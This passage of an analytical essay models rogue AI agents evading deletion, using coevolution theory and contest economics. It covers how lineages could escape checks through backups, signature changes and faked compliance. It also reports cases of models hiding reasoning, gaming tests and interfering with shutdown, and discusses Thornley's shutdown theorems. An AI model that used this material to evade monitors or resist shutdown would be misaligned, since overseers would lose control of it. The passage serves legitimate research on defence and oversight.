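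The gradient describes p and not survival, however, so to get the selection on speed we have to multiply it by the pressures from the lifespan model. With b at 0.1 and equal numbers of prey and predators, selection for speed is about 70 times weaker on prey that trail by 4 units than when the species were level, but more than 20 times stronger on predators that trail by 4 units. Those predators succeed in fewer than one attack in 400, so most of them starve, and even a tiny rise in p is a large proportional increase in their food.

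McLean and colleagues found this imbalance when they followed the race numerically. Predators sometimes improved until almost every attack succeeded, but prey never became good enough to make almost every attack fail. More often, p settled at a constant value in between. Both species kept getting faster at the same rate, so the gap between them stayed constant. Predators ended up ahead when prey greatly outnumbered them, and prey ended up ahead when the numbers were closer. Predators that starved more easily needed fewer prey per predator to end up ahead.

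A simplified calculation shows how p can settle. It assumes that background death rates are equal and that each species gets faster in proportion to the selection pressure on it. The speed gap stops changing when the two pressures are equal, which happens when b = (ap)² × Ny/Nx. With a = 1 and b = 0.025, p settles at 0.16 for one prey animal per predator and 0.5 for ten. If p drops below the balance point, selection becomes stronger on the predators and pushes p back up. At forty prey per predator the balance point reaches 1, and with more prey than that the predators keep gaining speed relative to the prey until they hardly ever miss.

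In the numerical results, either species could be ahead, even though the one with shorter generations has more chances to evolve in the same number of years.

### What the models leave out

Speed has no drawbacks in the speed model, so both species can keep getting faster forever. Real animals that build extra muscle need more food or raise fewer young. Dawkins and Krebs recognised such trade-offs but assumed that they would not change which side evolves faster. That assumption seems safe only if the trade-offs are similar for both sides. Zu, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, built a model in which better attack and defence reduce growth or raise the death rate. For one broad class of prey trade-offs, they found five possible outcomes, depending partly on how the predators' losses increase as their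 attack improves. In a model with trade-offs, the same side may therefore not always get ahead.

Both of McLean and colleagues' models also fix the number of animals, so they don't address Abrams's objection that prey may become more common as they become harder to catch. The inequality gives some idea of the effect. In the earlier example, where rabbits become twice as hard to catch and twice as common, each fox's catch (ap) stays the same while the number of rabbits per fox doubles. The threshold for b halves, so the balance of pressure shifts towards the foxes. Foxes that fail might also attack more often, which would affect rabbits much as having more foxes would. McLean and colleagues expect this to raise the pressure on prey when predators fall behind, but they did not model it.

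The models also leave out interactions between the effects of several enemies. Other predators appear only as part of the prey's background deaths, on the assumption that different traits protect against them. But a rabbit's speed may help it escape from dogs and people as well as foxes, in which case the total selection on speed would be stronger than the models suggest. This gap is common in the field. According to *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution*, Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis originally concerned many species at once, but most later studies dealt with pairs because it is difficult to model more species.

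The random choice of targets is another simplification. *Coevolutionary patterns caused by prey selection* (2018) compared predators that attack at random with predators that choose the prey their own traits best match. The selective pressures in the model were symmetrical in shape, but choosing prey could still produce a stable but lopsided outcome. Real predators often choose sick or old animals. If those animals would have died before breeding anyway, killing them puts little pressure on the prey to improve.

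### Pressure and response

Selection pressure alone does not determine how fast a species evolves, since evolution also needs inherited variation. The breeder's equation combines the two:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S (not to be confused with Sx or Sy above) is the selection differential, or how far selection shifts the average within a generation. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If prey are under twice as much selection as predators but have half the heritability, the two respond equally. In the speed model, both species always have the same spread of speeds, so neither runs out of variation.

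Low heritability can make the response to selection very slow. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* describes a red deer population in which females that gave birth earlier had more successful offspring over their lives. Selection shifted the average birth date 1.37 days earlier within a generation. Heritability was only 0.17, so the equation predicts a change of about a quarter of a day per generation, or about a day and a half over the 45 years of the study.

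The deer also illustrate that not all deaths cause selection. The predicted change over the study was about two days based only on the females that died of natural causes, but close to zero based on those that people culled.

The equation does not always predict well. According to *Climate change and mammals*, it predicted that American red squirrels would give birth 0.6 days earlier per generation, and researchers estimated an actual genetic change of 0.8 days. These figures are close, but a later reanalysis supported criticisms of the method used to estimate the second. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports that, in an experiment with lines selected for body size, size changed less than predicted and the equation predicted the wrong direction of change for maturity.

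The equation assumes that the trait itself affects survival or reproduction, and that the calculation includes any genetically linked traits that also affect them. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* points out that these assumptions are more plausible on a farm, where a breeder chooses animals by the trait, than in the wild. If faster rabbits also tend to be worse at fighting disease, a calculation based only on selection for speed will overstate how much rabbits' speed increases.

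### When slow evolution pays

The life-dinner principle contains two claims: that higher stakes produce stronger selection, and that the side under stronger selection gets ahead. McLean and colleagues mainly undermine the first. The second also has exceptions, but they occur between partners, not enemies.

In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied mutualisms, in which two species benefit each other but may compete over how the benefits are divided. They found that the species that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share. The name plays on the Red Queen race, in which fast evolution helps a species keep up.

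Suppose each species contains some members that demand a large share and some that settle for a small one. When a demanding member meets a modest one, the demanding one gets 2 and the modest one gets 1. Two demanding members get nothing, and two modest ones get 1.5 each. If half of each population is demanding, modest members do better in both species because they avoid the worst outcome. The species that evolves faster becomes mostly modest first. The slower species still has many demanding members, and most of the partners they meet are now modest. Against a modest partner, a demanding member gets 2 and a modest one only 1.5. The slower species ends up with the larger share because it was slower to become modest.

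The result depends on the payoffs. If two modest members get only 0.5 each, demanding gives the higher payoff when both populations are evenly split. The fast species then becomes demanding first and the slow one has to give in. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) notes that the slow side has the advantage in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model only when the payoff to two modest members is above 1.

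Veller and colleagues then added mutation and chance to the model, and both results reversed in the long run. With the payoff at 0.5, fast evolution helped at first but slow evolution helped eventually, while at 1.5 it was the other way round. The long-run outcome depended on the strength of selection and the size of the population, and differences in generation time and mutation rate had almost no lasting effect.

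Other models of partnership give different results on when evolving slowly helps. Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found that the fast species becomes highly cooperative while the slow one gives little in return. But Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, showed that fast evolution can win when many individuals interact at once, even where slow evolution would win if only two interacted. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that adding rewards or making the payoffs unequal could switch the advantage from one side to the other.

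The model of Veller and colleagues gives a much simpler answer for enemies. For example, a predator might search one of two places while its prey hides in one of them. The predator wins if they choose the same place, and otherwise the prey wins. The losing side does better by switching, so the side that evolves faster spends less time losing. If selection is strong and the two sides are equal except that useful variants arise three times as often on one, that side is winning about three-quarters of the time.

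Shorter generations, more frequent mutation, stronger selection and a larger population all helped a side in the long run. The only exception was that a higher mutation rate made no difference over the first 50 generations. These results support the second half of Dawkins and Krebs's argument when the enemies are otherwise equal. If higher stakes put one side under stronger selection, that side should benefit.

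A rogue AI agent and a defender trying to delete it are enemies in this sense, so neither should gain by adapting slowly. A rogue agent and the cloud host that profits from its payments might be closer to partners, at least until the host discovers that its customer is a rogue agent.

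## How strongly deletion selects on rogue AI agents

Deletion destroys a copy of a rogue AI agent as completely as a fox kills a rabbit. But a rabbit is the only carrier of its particular combination of genes, while a copy may have 999 duplicates running elsewhere. If the 1,000 copies are independent of one another, deleting one removes a thousandth of the lineage and any of the others can replace it, so the lineage's loss is closer to a fox missing dinner than to a rabbit dying.

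Deletion does much more damage to a lineage if its copies share something that defenders can find. If all 1,000 copies rent their servers through one account, the cloud host can delete them all by closing it. Defenders can also delete them all if the copies run on one host's machines or leave the same signature (a recognisable trace, such as a file or a pattern of network traffic), because a defender who has identified one copy can search for the rest. Copies made from the same files share a signature by default, so when defenders find one copy, a young lineage would probably lose something closer to all its copies than to a thousandth of them.

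Selection can still be strong when deletion barely harms the lineage. Copies that evade checks better than others become a larger share of the lineage, whether or not the deleted copies had duplicates. The strength of selection depends on how often defenders check each copy and what else could end it.

### Rogue agents as prey

Nobody has measured how often defenders would find rogue copies, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 100 defenders each make 4 checks a month, each check reaches one copy at random, and the capture probability p is 0.25. Each copy also dies of other causes at a rate of 0.5 a month.

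With 1,000 copies, each faces 0.4 checks a month, so defenders delete it at a rate of 0.1 a month. Deletion then causes one death in six. With 100 copies, each faces 4 checks a month and the deletion rate rises to 1 a month, so deletion causes two deaths in three.

In the lifespan model of McLean and colleagues, the selection pressure on prey is the share of deaths due to lost encounters, divided by p. The pressure on evasion is therefore 0.67 with 1,000 copies and 2.67 with 100, so a copy that lowers its p by one percentage point lives about 0.7% longer in the larger population and 2.7% longer in the smaller one.

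Deletion would end a copy's existence in either population, but the selection pressure differs by a factor of four. The pressure on a lineage would weaken as it spread, unless defenders also made more checks.

The difference greatly affects how long evolution takes. Suppose one copy acquires a change that halves its p, and its descendants inherit it. Among 100 copies, those descendants outgrow the others by 0.5 a month and would make up half the lineage in about nine months. Among 1,000 copies, the advantage is only 0.05 a month, and the same change would need more than eleven years. It would also probably disappear before then, since a single copy and its first few descendants can easily all be deleted by chance. The change has about a one-in-three chance of surviving this early period in the small population and a one-in-twelve chance in the large one.

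Evading deletion may also make a copy more likely to die in other ways. Suppose a copy can lower p from 0.25 to 0.20 by moving to a more expensive host, but it then runs out of money more often, which raises its monthly death rate from other causes from 0.50 to 0.53. Among 100 copies, moving lowers its deletion rate by 0.2 a month, which far outweighs the added risk. Among 1,000 copies, moving lowers that rate by only 0.02, so a copy that moves dies sooner on average than one that stays. For the same reason, it was a mistake for a bird to throw out odd-looking eggs when cuckoos were rare.

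### Unpaid bills and obsolescence

The "other deaths" in the example would have several causes. A copy on a rented server stops when it cannot pay, and a copy on a hijacked device stops when the owner replaces the device. A copy can also become obsolete if newer AI systems take the paid work it depended on, or if a routine software update closes the security hole it used to reach new machines.

These deaths weaken selection on evasion because they end evasive and careless copies alike. With the number of checks and p unchanged, the pressure depends heavily on how common they are:

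| Other deaths per copy per month | Pressure with 1,000 copies | Pressure with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.33 |

In the middle row, a copy among 1,000 lives 9% longer if it halves its p and 71% longer if it halves its risk from everything else. Selection would therefore improve such a lineage's ability to earn money much more than its ability to hide. Among 100 copies, halving p helps more, lengthening a copy's life by 50%, compared with 20% for halving the other risks.

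The two kinds of death can overlap. If a bank freezes the account that pays for a copy's server, the copy dies of an unpaid bill, but a defender caused the death. Counting only the copies that defenders delete directly would therefore understate the selection for evasion. Rogue agents that steal computing power would have no bills to pay, so deletion would probably account for a larger share of their deaths.

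### Agents as parasites

The prey comparison assumes that defenders can make only a fixed number of checks, so each copy is safer when there are more copies. A human security team works roughly like this, because it can investigate only so many cases a month. But much of computer security consists of scanners that run on each machine. If we instead compare a rogue agent to a parasite, each machine is a host, and a copy that reaches a new machine also meets a new scanner.

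Suppose every machine's scanner makes 4 checks a month, with p still at 0.25. The pressure on evasion is 2.67 whether the lineage has 100 copies or 100,000, so growth doesn't make each copy safer. Most real defence would probably combine scanners, which keep up some pressure at any population size, with investigators, who add a lot while copies are few.

Like a parasite, an agent can do well despite a short life if it reaches new hosts before the old one gets rid of it. The number of new copies that a copy makes in its life is its copying rate multiplied by its lifespan, so copying 10% faster raises the total by 10%. In the population of 1,000 that share 400 checks, this is slightly more than a copy gains by halving p. Weak deletion may therefore favour agents that spread quickly over agents that hide well, unless spreading makes them much easier to notice. Among 100 copies, or on machines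 with their own scanners, a copy gains five times as much by halving p as by copying 10% faster.

### More checks and more thorough checks

Defenders who make more checks delete more copies, but they also strengthen selection for copies that evade them. The second effect has a limit. With p at 0.25 and other deaths at 0.5 a month, the pressure changes as follows:

| Checks per copy per month | Average life of a copy | Pressure on evasion |
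|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 days | 0.67 |
| 2 | 30 days | 2.00 |
| 4 | 20 days | 2.67 |
| 40 | 3 days | 3.81 |

As checks become more frequent, the pressure approaches a limit of 1/p, or 4, because deletion cannot cause more than 100% of deaths. Going from 0.4 to 4 checks a month quadruples the pressure, but going from 4 to 40 increases it by less than half and shortens the average copy's life to a seventh of what it was.

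Defenders who worry about selecting for more evasive agents have little reason to stop at 4 checks a month, because that rate already creates two-thirds of the pressure they can create at this p. At 40 checks a month, a lineage whose copies take a week to reproduce would also die out, unless a much more evasive variant appeared in time. Moderate checking is riskier because it can put strong pressure on a lineage without eliminating it.

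The ceiling of 1/p seems to imply that weak checks select more strongly than thorough ones. Suppose one group of defenders makes 20 weak checks per copy a month, each with p = 0.05, and another makes 2 thorough checks per copy a month, each with p = 0.5. Both groups delete at a rate of 1 per copy per month, but the selection pressure is 13.3 under the weak checks and 1.33 under the thorough ones.

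Whether this tenfold difference is real depends on how evasion changes p. If a new trick lowers p by one percentage point against either kind of check, a copy lives 15% longer under weak checks but only 1.4% longer under thorough ones. A trick might do this if it removed one trace that both kinds of check look for, and the thorough checks also look for many others.

But many weak checks do not select any harder than a few thorough ones when a change in behavior lowers p by the same proportion under both. If a copy shuts itself down at random for a fifth of the time, it misses a fifth of the checks of either kind, so p falls from 0.05 to 0.04 under weak checks and from 0.5 to 0.4 under thorough ones. Deletions fall by a fifth either way, and the copy gains the same 15%.

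Proportional changes seem the more natural assumption for most kinds of hiding, so defenders should not avoid frequent light checks merely because 1/p is large. Light checks are often identical, which is a better reason for caution. If a scanner looks for one file name 20 times a month, it will soon delete every copy that has the file and never delete a copy that lacks it. The lineage can then escape by changing only the file name. Varying what the checks look for would make any single change less useful.

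### When many copies fail together

So far defenders have deleted copies one at a time. If a shared account or signature lets them delete many at once, a lineage's average losses become a misleading guide to how fast it must grow to survive. Suppose two lineages each lose 10% of their copies a month on average. One loses 10% every month. The other usually loses nothing, but about one month in nine a defender finds its shared account and deletes 90% of it. To keep its size, the first lineage must grow by 11% a month through copying, while the second must grow by about 29% because it has to multiply tenfold to recover from each mass deletion.

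*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two finance researchers at MIT, presents a model based on this difference. Copies in the same lineage may share weights, hardware or infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them. Over many generations, selection favours the inherited behaviour with the highest compounded growth, even if another behaviour produces more offspring on average. A lineage whose copies behave in different ways can therefore outgrow one whose copies all do what usually works best.

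A rogue lineage might gain in this way by keeping some copies with a slower, more expensive host. The advantage depends on copies behaving differently at the same time, and it disappears in a variant of the model where all copies act together. Rogue copies with the same weights and prompt might well all choose the same host.

Lo and Zhao mainly study AI systems that rely on people to restart them after a shared failure. If people prefer to restart systems that have been useful to them, being useful works as a kind of insurance. Suppose shared failures occur in 2% of generations and being useful takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people make no errors and a lineage can't recover on its own, it grows fastest when its copies are useful 20% of the time. Once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection no longer favours being useful at all.

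Defenders would not restart a rogue agent, so it would have to recover by itself. With human help set to zero, Lo and Zhao's growth formula implies that a lineage does best by spending a share of its resources on recovery equal to the chance of a shared failure. For example, if defenders wipe out most copies in 5% of generations, the best share is 5%. Mass deletion would select for backups, such as dormant copies of the weights in places defenders do not check. A lineage with good backups could persist even if it lost nearly every encounter with defenders.

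### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Deletion can also influence whether AI systems become rogue. A developer or cloud host that shuts down misbehaving systems favours whichever systems avoid being shut down, and obedience is only one way to do that. Lo and Zhao examine this with four inherited types of behaviour. Self-directed systems use all their resources to replicate. Compliant systems do what humans want, which reduces their growth by a share c. Display systems are self-directed but incur a penalty c_D to look compliant. Escape systems incur a penalty c_E to replicate outside the channels that humans control.

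Humans penalise any system they judge to be self-directed by removing a share π of its offspring. They misjudge self-directed and compliant systems alike with probability ε. Lo and Zhao leave out shared failures here and assume that display and escape always avoid the penalty. In their example, c is 0.10, ε is 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20. Relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises, the four types grow as follows:

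| Type | Relative growth | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 − (1 − ε)π | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliance | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A penalty of 0.1 is too weak, because a self-directed system loses less to the penalty than a compliant one loses by complying. A penalty of 0.9 is too strong, because humans wrongly judge a tenth of compliant systems to be self-directed, and penalising them that heavily leaves them worse off than systems that fake compliance. Real compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Deletion is a penalty of 1, so in this example it favours faking compliance.

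The upper limit on the penalty depends on how often humans make mistakes. If they halve their error rate to 5%, no penalty is too strong under the same formulas, and even certain deletion favours compliance. If the error rate rises to 30%, no penalty works. A developer that plans to delete misbehaving systems should therefore worry more about deleting the wrong ones than about being too harsh. But better accuracy does not help if faking compliance is no more burdensome for an agent than complying, because faking it then always does at least as well.

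The escape type is the closest to a rogue agent, and the model's least realistic assumption here is that nobody penalises it. Defenders who delete rogue copies raise the cost of escape. If escape would otherwise cost only 0.12, any penalty above about 0.22 would favour escape over compliance. If deletions raise that cost to 0.15 or more, the upper limit on the penalty returns to 0.556. Hunting rogue agents can therefore help keep compliance worthwhile among systems still under human control, even if it makes the surviving rogue agents harder to catch.

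Some evidence suggests that strong optimisation produces display. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which penalising misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning led the models to hide it instead of stopping. Their 2026 companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, gives an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and the system keeps the successful versions. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect made-up tool use. In both cases humans set up the test and defined success, so this is better evidence about selection by developers than about selection by defenders in the wild.

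Compliance may not last once an AI system has escaped. Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance puts a system at a 5% disadvantage each generation. After 50 generations without control, the ratio of fully compliant systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value. A generation in their model is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts from about three months to a year. If a rogue agent copied itself once a month, 50 generations would take about four years.

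But selection can only spread a less compliant type that already exists, and it can take a long time. In three simulated cases where some compliance remained advantageous, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to approach its long-run balance. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, which seems right because nobody has good estimates of the costs.

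### Deletion is a slow teacher

A useful change might need eleven years to spread among 1,000 copies if the copies inherit it and do nothing else to improve. The companion paper compares this Darwinian evolution, in which behaviour is fixed at birth and the better-adapted lineage gradually takes over, with two faster kinds. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also try out variants of their behaviour and keep the best.

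In Lo and Zhao's test, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which lets it reproduce in a given generation. The test begins when the chance that the first action is the right one rises from 40% to 60%. A lineage then grows fastest if 60% of its members choose the first action, but only one individual in 10,000 already belongs to such a lineage. The rest still choose it 40% of the time. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap to 60% each generation, and a single trial variant closes a random share of it, up to half.

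Under Darwinian evolution, the population took about 145 generations on average to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour. Lamarckian evolution took 22 generations and agent-directed evolution took 6.2. Trying ten variants per generation instead of one reduced the average for agent-directed evolution only to 3.9.

Much of the delay under Darwinian selection comes from the adapted lineage starting out rare. Lo and Zhao's formula implies that each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. Learning removes this delay because poorly adapted individuals can improve without waiting for others to replace them. In the long run, though, learning beats selection in this example only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap each generation.

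These results suggest that a calculation based only on deletions could greatly underestimate how fast a rogue lineage improves. The exact ratio should not carry over, because Lo and Zhao assume that learning and trial variants always move behaviour in the right direction. A rogue copy would have much poorer information, because defenders can delete a copy without revealing how they found it, and a surviving copy may not know whether its precautions worked or nobody was looking.

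The companion paper also covers learning that aims at the wrong target. Suppose copies conclude that defenders find them through network traffic, when defenders actually trace their payments. The copies would get better at disguising their traffic but gain little from it. Trying more variants would only lead them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Deletions would still favour copies that happened to pay in less traceable ways, so selection could eventually correct the error.

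This correction is slower when planning is only partly wrong. In the example above, if the population learns to choose the first action 50% of the time instead of 60%, it recovers about three-quarters of the growth it was losing. The fully adapted lineage then has only about a quarter of its original advantage and needs about four times as long to take over. A rogue lineage with fairly good plans would therefore lose fewer copies, but deletions would also improve it less.

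### Evasion without a motive to survive

Selection can make a lineage hard to delete even if none of its copies has a preference about being deleted, just as it shifted copies away from the known internet address in the earlier example. Conversely, a single agent that nobody has ever tried to delete might resist its first shutdown because of what it wants. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) studied when to expect this in *The shutdown problem*. He proved three theorems that suggest it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

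In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These choices differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. One condition is that the agent's preference between two prospects does not change when a third becomes available.

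This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. The third theorem is that agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will make larger ones.

An agent's patience can greatly affect how much it gains by preventing its shutdown. Suppose an agent values a day of operation now at 1 and each later day at a fixed fraction of the day before, and expects someone to shut it down permanently in ten days. If the fraction is 0.9, preventing the shutdown is worth as much to it as about 3.5 days of operation now. If the fraction is 0.99, it is worth about 90. The more patient agent is much better suited to a long project and also has much more reason to resist shutdown.

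Under Thornley's theorems, a capable agent may leave the shutdown button alone if it violates at least one of his conditions. He offers the theorems partly as a guide to where designers should look. On a first look, he found no condition that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

The theorems concern one agent and one button, so duplicates complicate them. If 999 duplicates will carry on with its task, an agent that only wants the task finished may lose almost nothing when defenders delete it, whereas an agent that wants its own process to continue loses everything. The first agent might accept deletion, but selection would still favour any of its duplicates that happened to be harder to delete. A lineage could therefore become more evasive even though each copy had little reason to resist.

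In 2025, experimenters reported that some language models had interfered with attempts to shut them down during a task. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation, but critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told to finish a set of tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle to remove if its instructions don't make clear that the shutdown takes priority.

The critics' explanation is consistent with Thornley's argument, which does not depend on an agent valuing survival for its own sake. If ambiguity is the whole cause, clearer instructions should largely solve the problem. They would help much less with a rogue agent, because the person trying to shut it down may be unable to give it instructions.

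Under either explanation, the experiments are not evidence of selection by deletion, because the models had not descended from copies that survived earlier shutdowns. The models' behaviour must have come from their training, their instructions or both. To detect such selection, researchers would have to follow a lineage over time and find that the copies defenders missed had passed on the traits that made them hard to find.

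## What defenders have at stake and when they escalate

The starvation formula in McLean and colleagues' lifespan model fits defenders badly, because a security team that misses a rogue agent usually stays in business, while a fox that misses enough rabbits starves. No cloud host would close twice as soon because it deleted half as many rogue copies. Setting b, the predator's sensitivity to failed hunts, close to zero doesn't make the formula fit. In the earlier worked example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the pressure on predators from 0.33 to 0.004, which implies that defenders would hardly improve.

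A failure that people notice can give defenders more resources, whereas a fox that misses a rabbit gets no extra food. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It then assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. But a team that quietly deletes every copy of a rogue agent before it does harm may find it hard to justify its budget.

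Defenders' effort therefore depends more on what their managers think they could lose than on how many copies the defenders have missed. Economists use contest models to study how much effort each side will make in such situations.

### Efforts in proportion to stakes

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard contest model in 1980 to describe lobbyists competing for a government favour. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a rogue agent has a stake of V₁ and makes an effort of x₁, while the defender has a stake of V₂ and makes an effort of x₂, the agent wins with probability

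x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

Each side pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. The agent's expected gain is therefore V₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁, and it should keep adding effort until one more unit brings in only one more unit of expected winnings. The same goes for the defender. Differentiating gives a condition for each side:

V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁. The efforts therefore stand in the same ratio as the stakes. Substituting this back into the first condition gives the agent's effort:

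x₁ = V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²

If the agent's stake is 1 and the defender's is 4, the agent's effort is 0.16 and the defender's is 0.64. The agent wins 20% of the time.

In the model, as in the life-dinner principle, the side with more to lose tries harder and wins more often. But the model measures stakes and efforts in the same units, such as dollars, so even a copy facing deletion has a stake of some specific amount, not "everything". Suppose a copy earns its lineage $5 a month after paying for its server, and would last another ten months if it weren't deleted. Deleting it costs the lineage about $50, or less if a duplicate can take over its work. If leaving the copy alone would cost the defender $200, the defender has four times as much at stake, even though only the copy faces deletion. The agent should then spend $8 on the encounter and the defender $32.

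The defender's stake also affects how much the agent spends. If the agent's stake stays at 1, the results are as follows:

| Defender's stake | Agent's effort | Defender's effort | Agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1% |

The agent makes the most effort when it and the defender have equal stakes. Against a defender with much more at stake, extra effort is mostly wasted, so the agent cuts back. More effort by defenders therefore need not provoke rogue agents to try harder, and could discourage them. This applies only to an agent that can judge what it is up against and choose its effort accordingly, which a lineage that changes only through deletions cannot do.

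One side's effort may also be more productive. If each dollar the agent spends achieves as much as four of the defender's, spending is still proportional to stakes, but with stakes of 1 and 4 the agent now wins half the time. Both sides also spend more, with the agent's spending rising to 0.25 and the defender's to 1. An agent with a small stake therefore won't necessarily lose if hiding is much cheaper than searching.

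### An agent with little to spend

So far the agent could spend as much as it liked, but a copy that runs on a hijacked device and earns very little may not be able to. Suppose it can spend only 1, while the defender has 100 at stake. If the defender spends y, its expected gain is 100y/(1 + y) − y, which is highest when (1 + y)² = 100. The defender therefore spends 9, and the agent wins 10% of the time.

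The limit matters only if the agent would otherwise spend more, which here requires a stake above about 11. If the agent also had a stake of 100 and no limit, each side would spend 25 and win half the time. The limit would therefore cut this agent's chance of winning from 50% to 10%.

The defender's advantage grows slowly with its stake, because the agent's chance of winning is one divided by the square root of that stake. A defender with a stake of 400 spends 19 and still loses 5% of encounters. The agent's chance falls to 1% only when the defender has a stake of 10,000 and spends 99.

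Winning could also increase a rogue agent's budget. If the agent takes over more machines and can spend 4, a defender with a stake of 100 raises its spending from 9 to 16, but the agent's chance of winning still doubles to 20%. This gives defenders a reason to act while a lineage's budget is still small. The basic model omits this reason because it treats each encounter as separate.

### When nobody's share of the loss is large

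The loss of 100 may also be split among many people. Suppose a rogue agent with a stake of 1 threatens 1,000 victims with a loss of 0.1 each. Tracking down the agent would protect them all, so each victim benefits from whatever the others spend. If they don't cooperate, the agent wins about 91% of the time, as in the first row of the table.

*Rent-Seeking for Pure Public Goods* (1990), by the economists Eliakim Katz, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Rosenberg, showed why having more victims does not increase total spending on defence. Each victim weighs extra spending against the reduction in its own expected loss and ignores the benefit to the other 999. Once total spending reaches what a single victim with 0.1 at stake would spend alone, no victim wants to add more. The thousand victims together spend 0.008, about a tenth of what the agent spends.

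The victims would do much better by acting together. With a combined stake of 100, they would spend about 0.98 in total, or roughly 0.001 each, and the agent would win 1% of the time. Each victim's expected loss would fall from 0.091 to 0.001. Even with its contribution added, each victim's total loss would be almost 50 times smaller.

The economist Kyung Hwan Baik extended the analysis to groups whose members have different amounts at stake. In papers published in 1993 and 2008, he found that only the member with the most at stake makes any effort, while the others rely on that member. Suppose one of the thousand victims is a cloud host with a stake of 5. The host provides the whole defence and the agent wins 17% of the time, so one large defender achieves far more than 999 small ones. The internet providers that quarantined customers infected with Mirai were in a similar position, since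 a customer whose camera had joined a botnet had little reason to act.

These results depend on the defence being shared. If each owner can keep the agent out by locking its own machine, the agent has to win 1,000 separate contests. The agent's stake of 1 is then only 0.001 per machine, while each owner still has 0.1 at stake, so the agent wins about 1% of the contests. Rogue agents would therefore do best where locks fail and owners have to rely on someone else to hunt the intruder.

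### Owners who seldom meet a rogue agent

Even a simple defense may be a poor investment for an owner who will probably never need it. The rare-enemy principle applies to security budgets much as it does to birds that rarely meet cuckoos. Suppose an owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of meeting a rogue agent that would cause $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50 a year, so a monitoring service that costs $500 a year would cost more than it saves, even if it never failed.

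A cloud host with a million such customers would face about a thousand rogue agents a year. The customers' expected losses would total $50 million, enough to pay for a large security team. But the host will pay for one only if it bears a good part of those losses itself, through compensation, lawsuits or customers leaving.

AI developers are even better placed to notice misbehaviour by the agents they run. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, a search that no single target could have carried out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some may already have noticed it. However, a developer would lose this view if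 an agent moved to hardware the developer does not control, and detection would then fall to cloud hosts and owners with less experience of such agents.

### What spam costs each side

Spam shows how hard people will fight something that is only a nuisance to each of them. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), the computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on preventing spam probably exceeded $1 billion. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, spammers earned about $8 million, and defenders spent more than $120 for every dollar spammers earned.

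Spammers cannot keep spending more than they earn. If the contest model applies, defenders must therefore have had more than 120 times as much at stake, and spammers should have won less than 1% of encounters. The 1% figure assumes that a dollar achieves as much on either side. That is doubtful, because spammers can send another million emails from hijacked computers for almost nothing. But the spending alone shows that an attack can provoke an enormous defence even when it is only a nuisance to each victim.

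The thousand victims in the earlier example spent almost nothing, so something must have combined the small losses of email users into a reason to fight spam. The most likely explanation is that email providers filter messages for millions of people at once and lose customers if they let too much spam through. Rogue agents would face the same kind of opposition if they bothered the customers of a few large firms, but much less if they bothered people whom no firm had a reason to protect.

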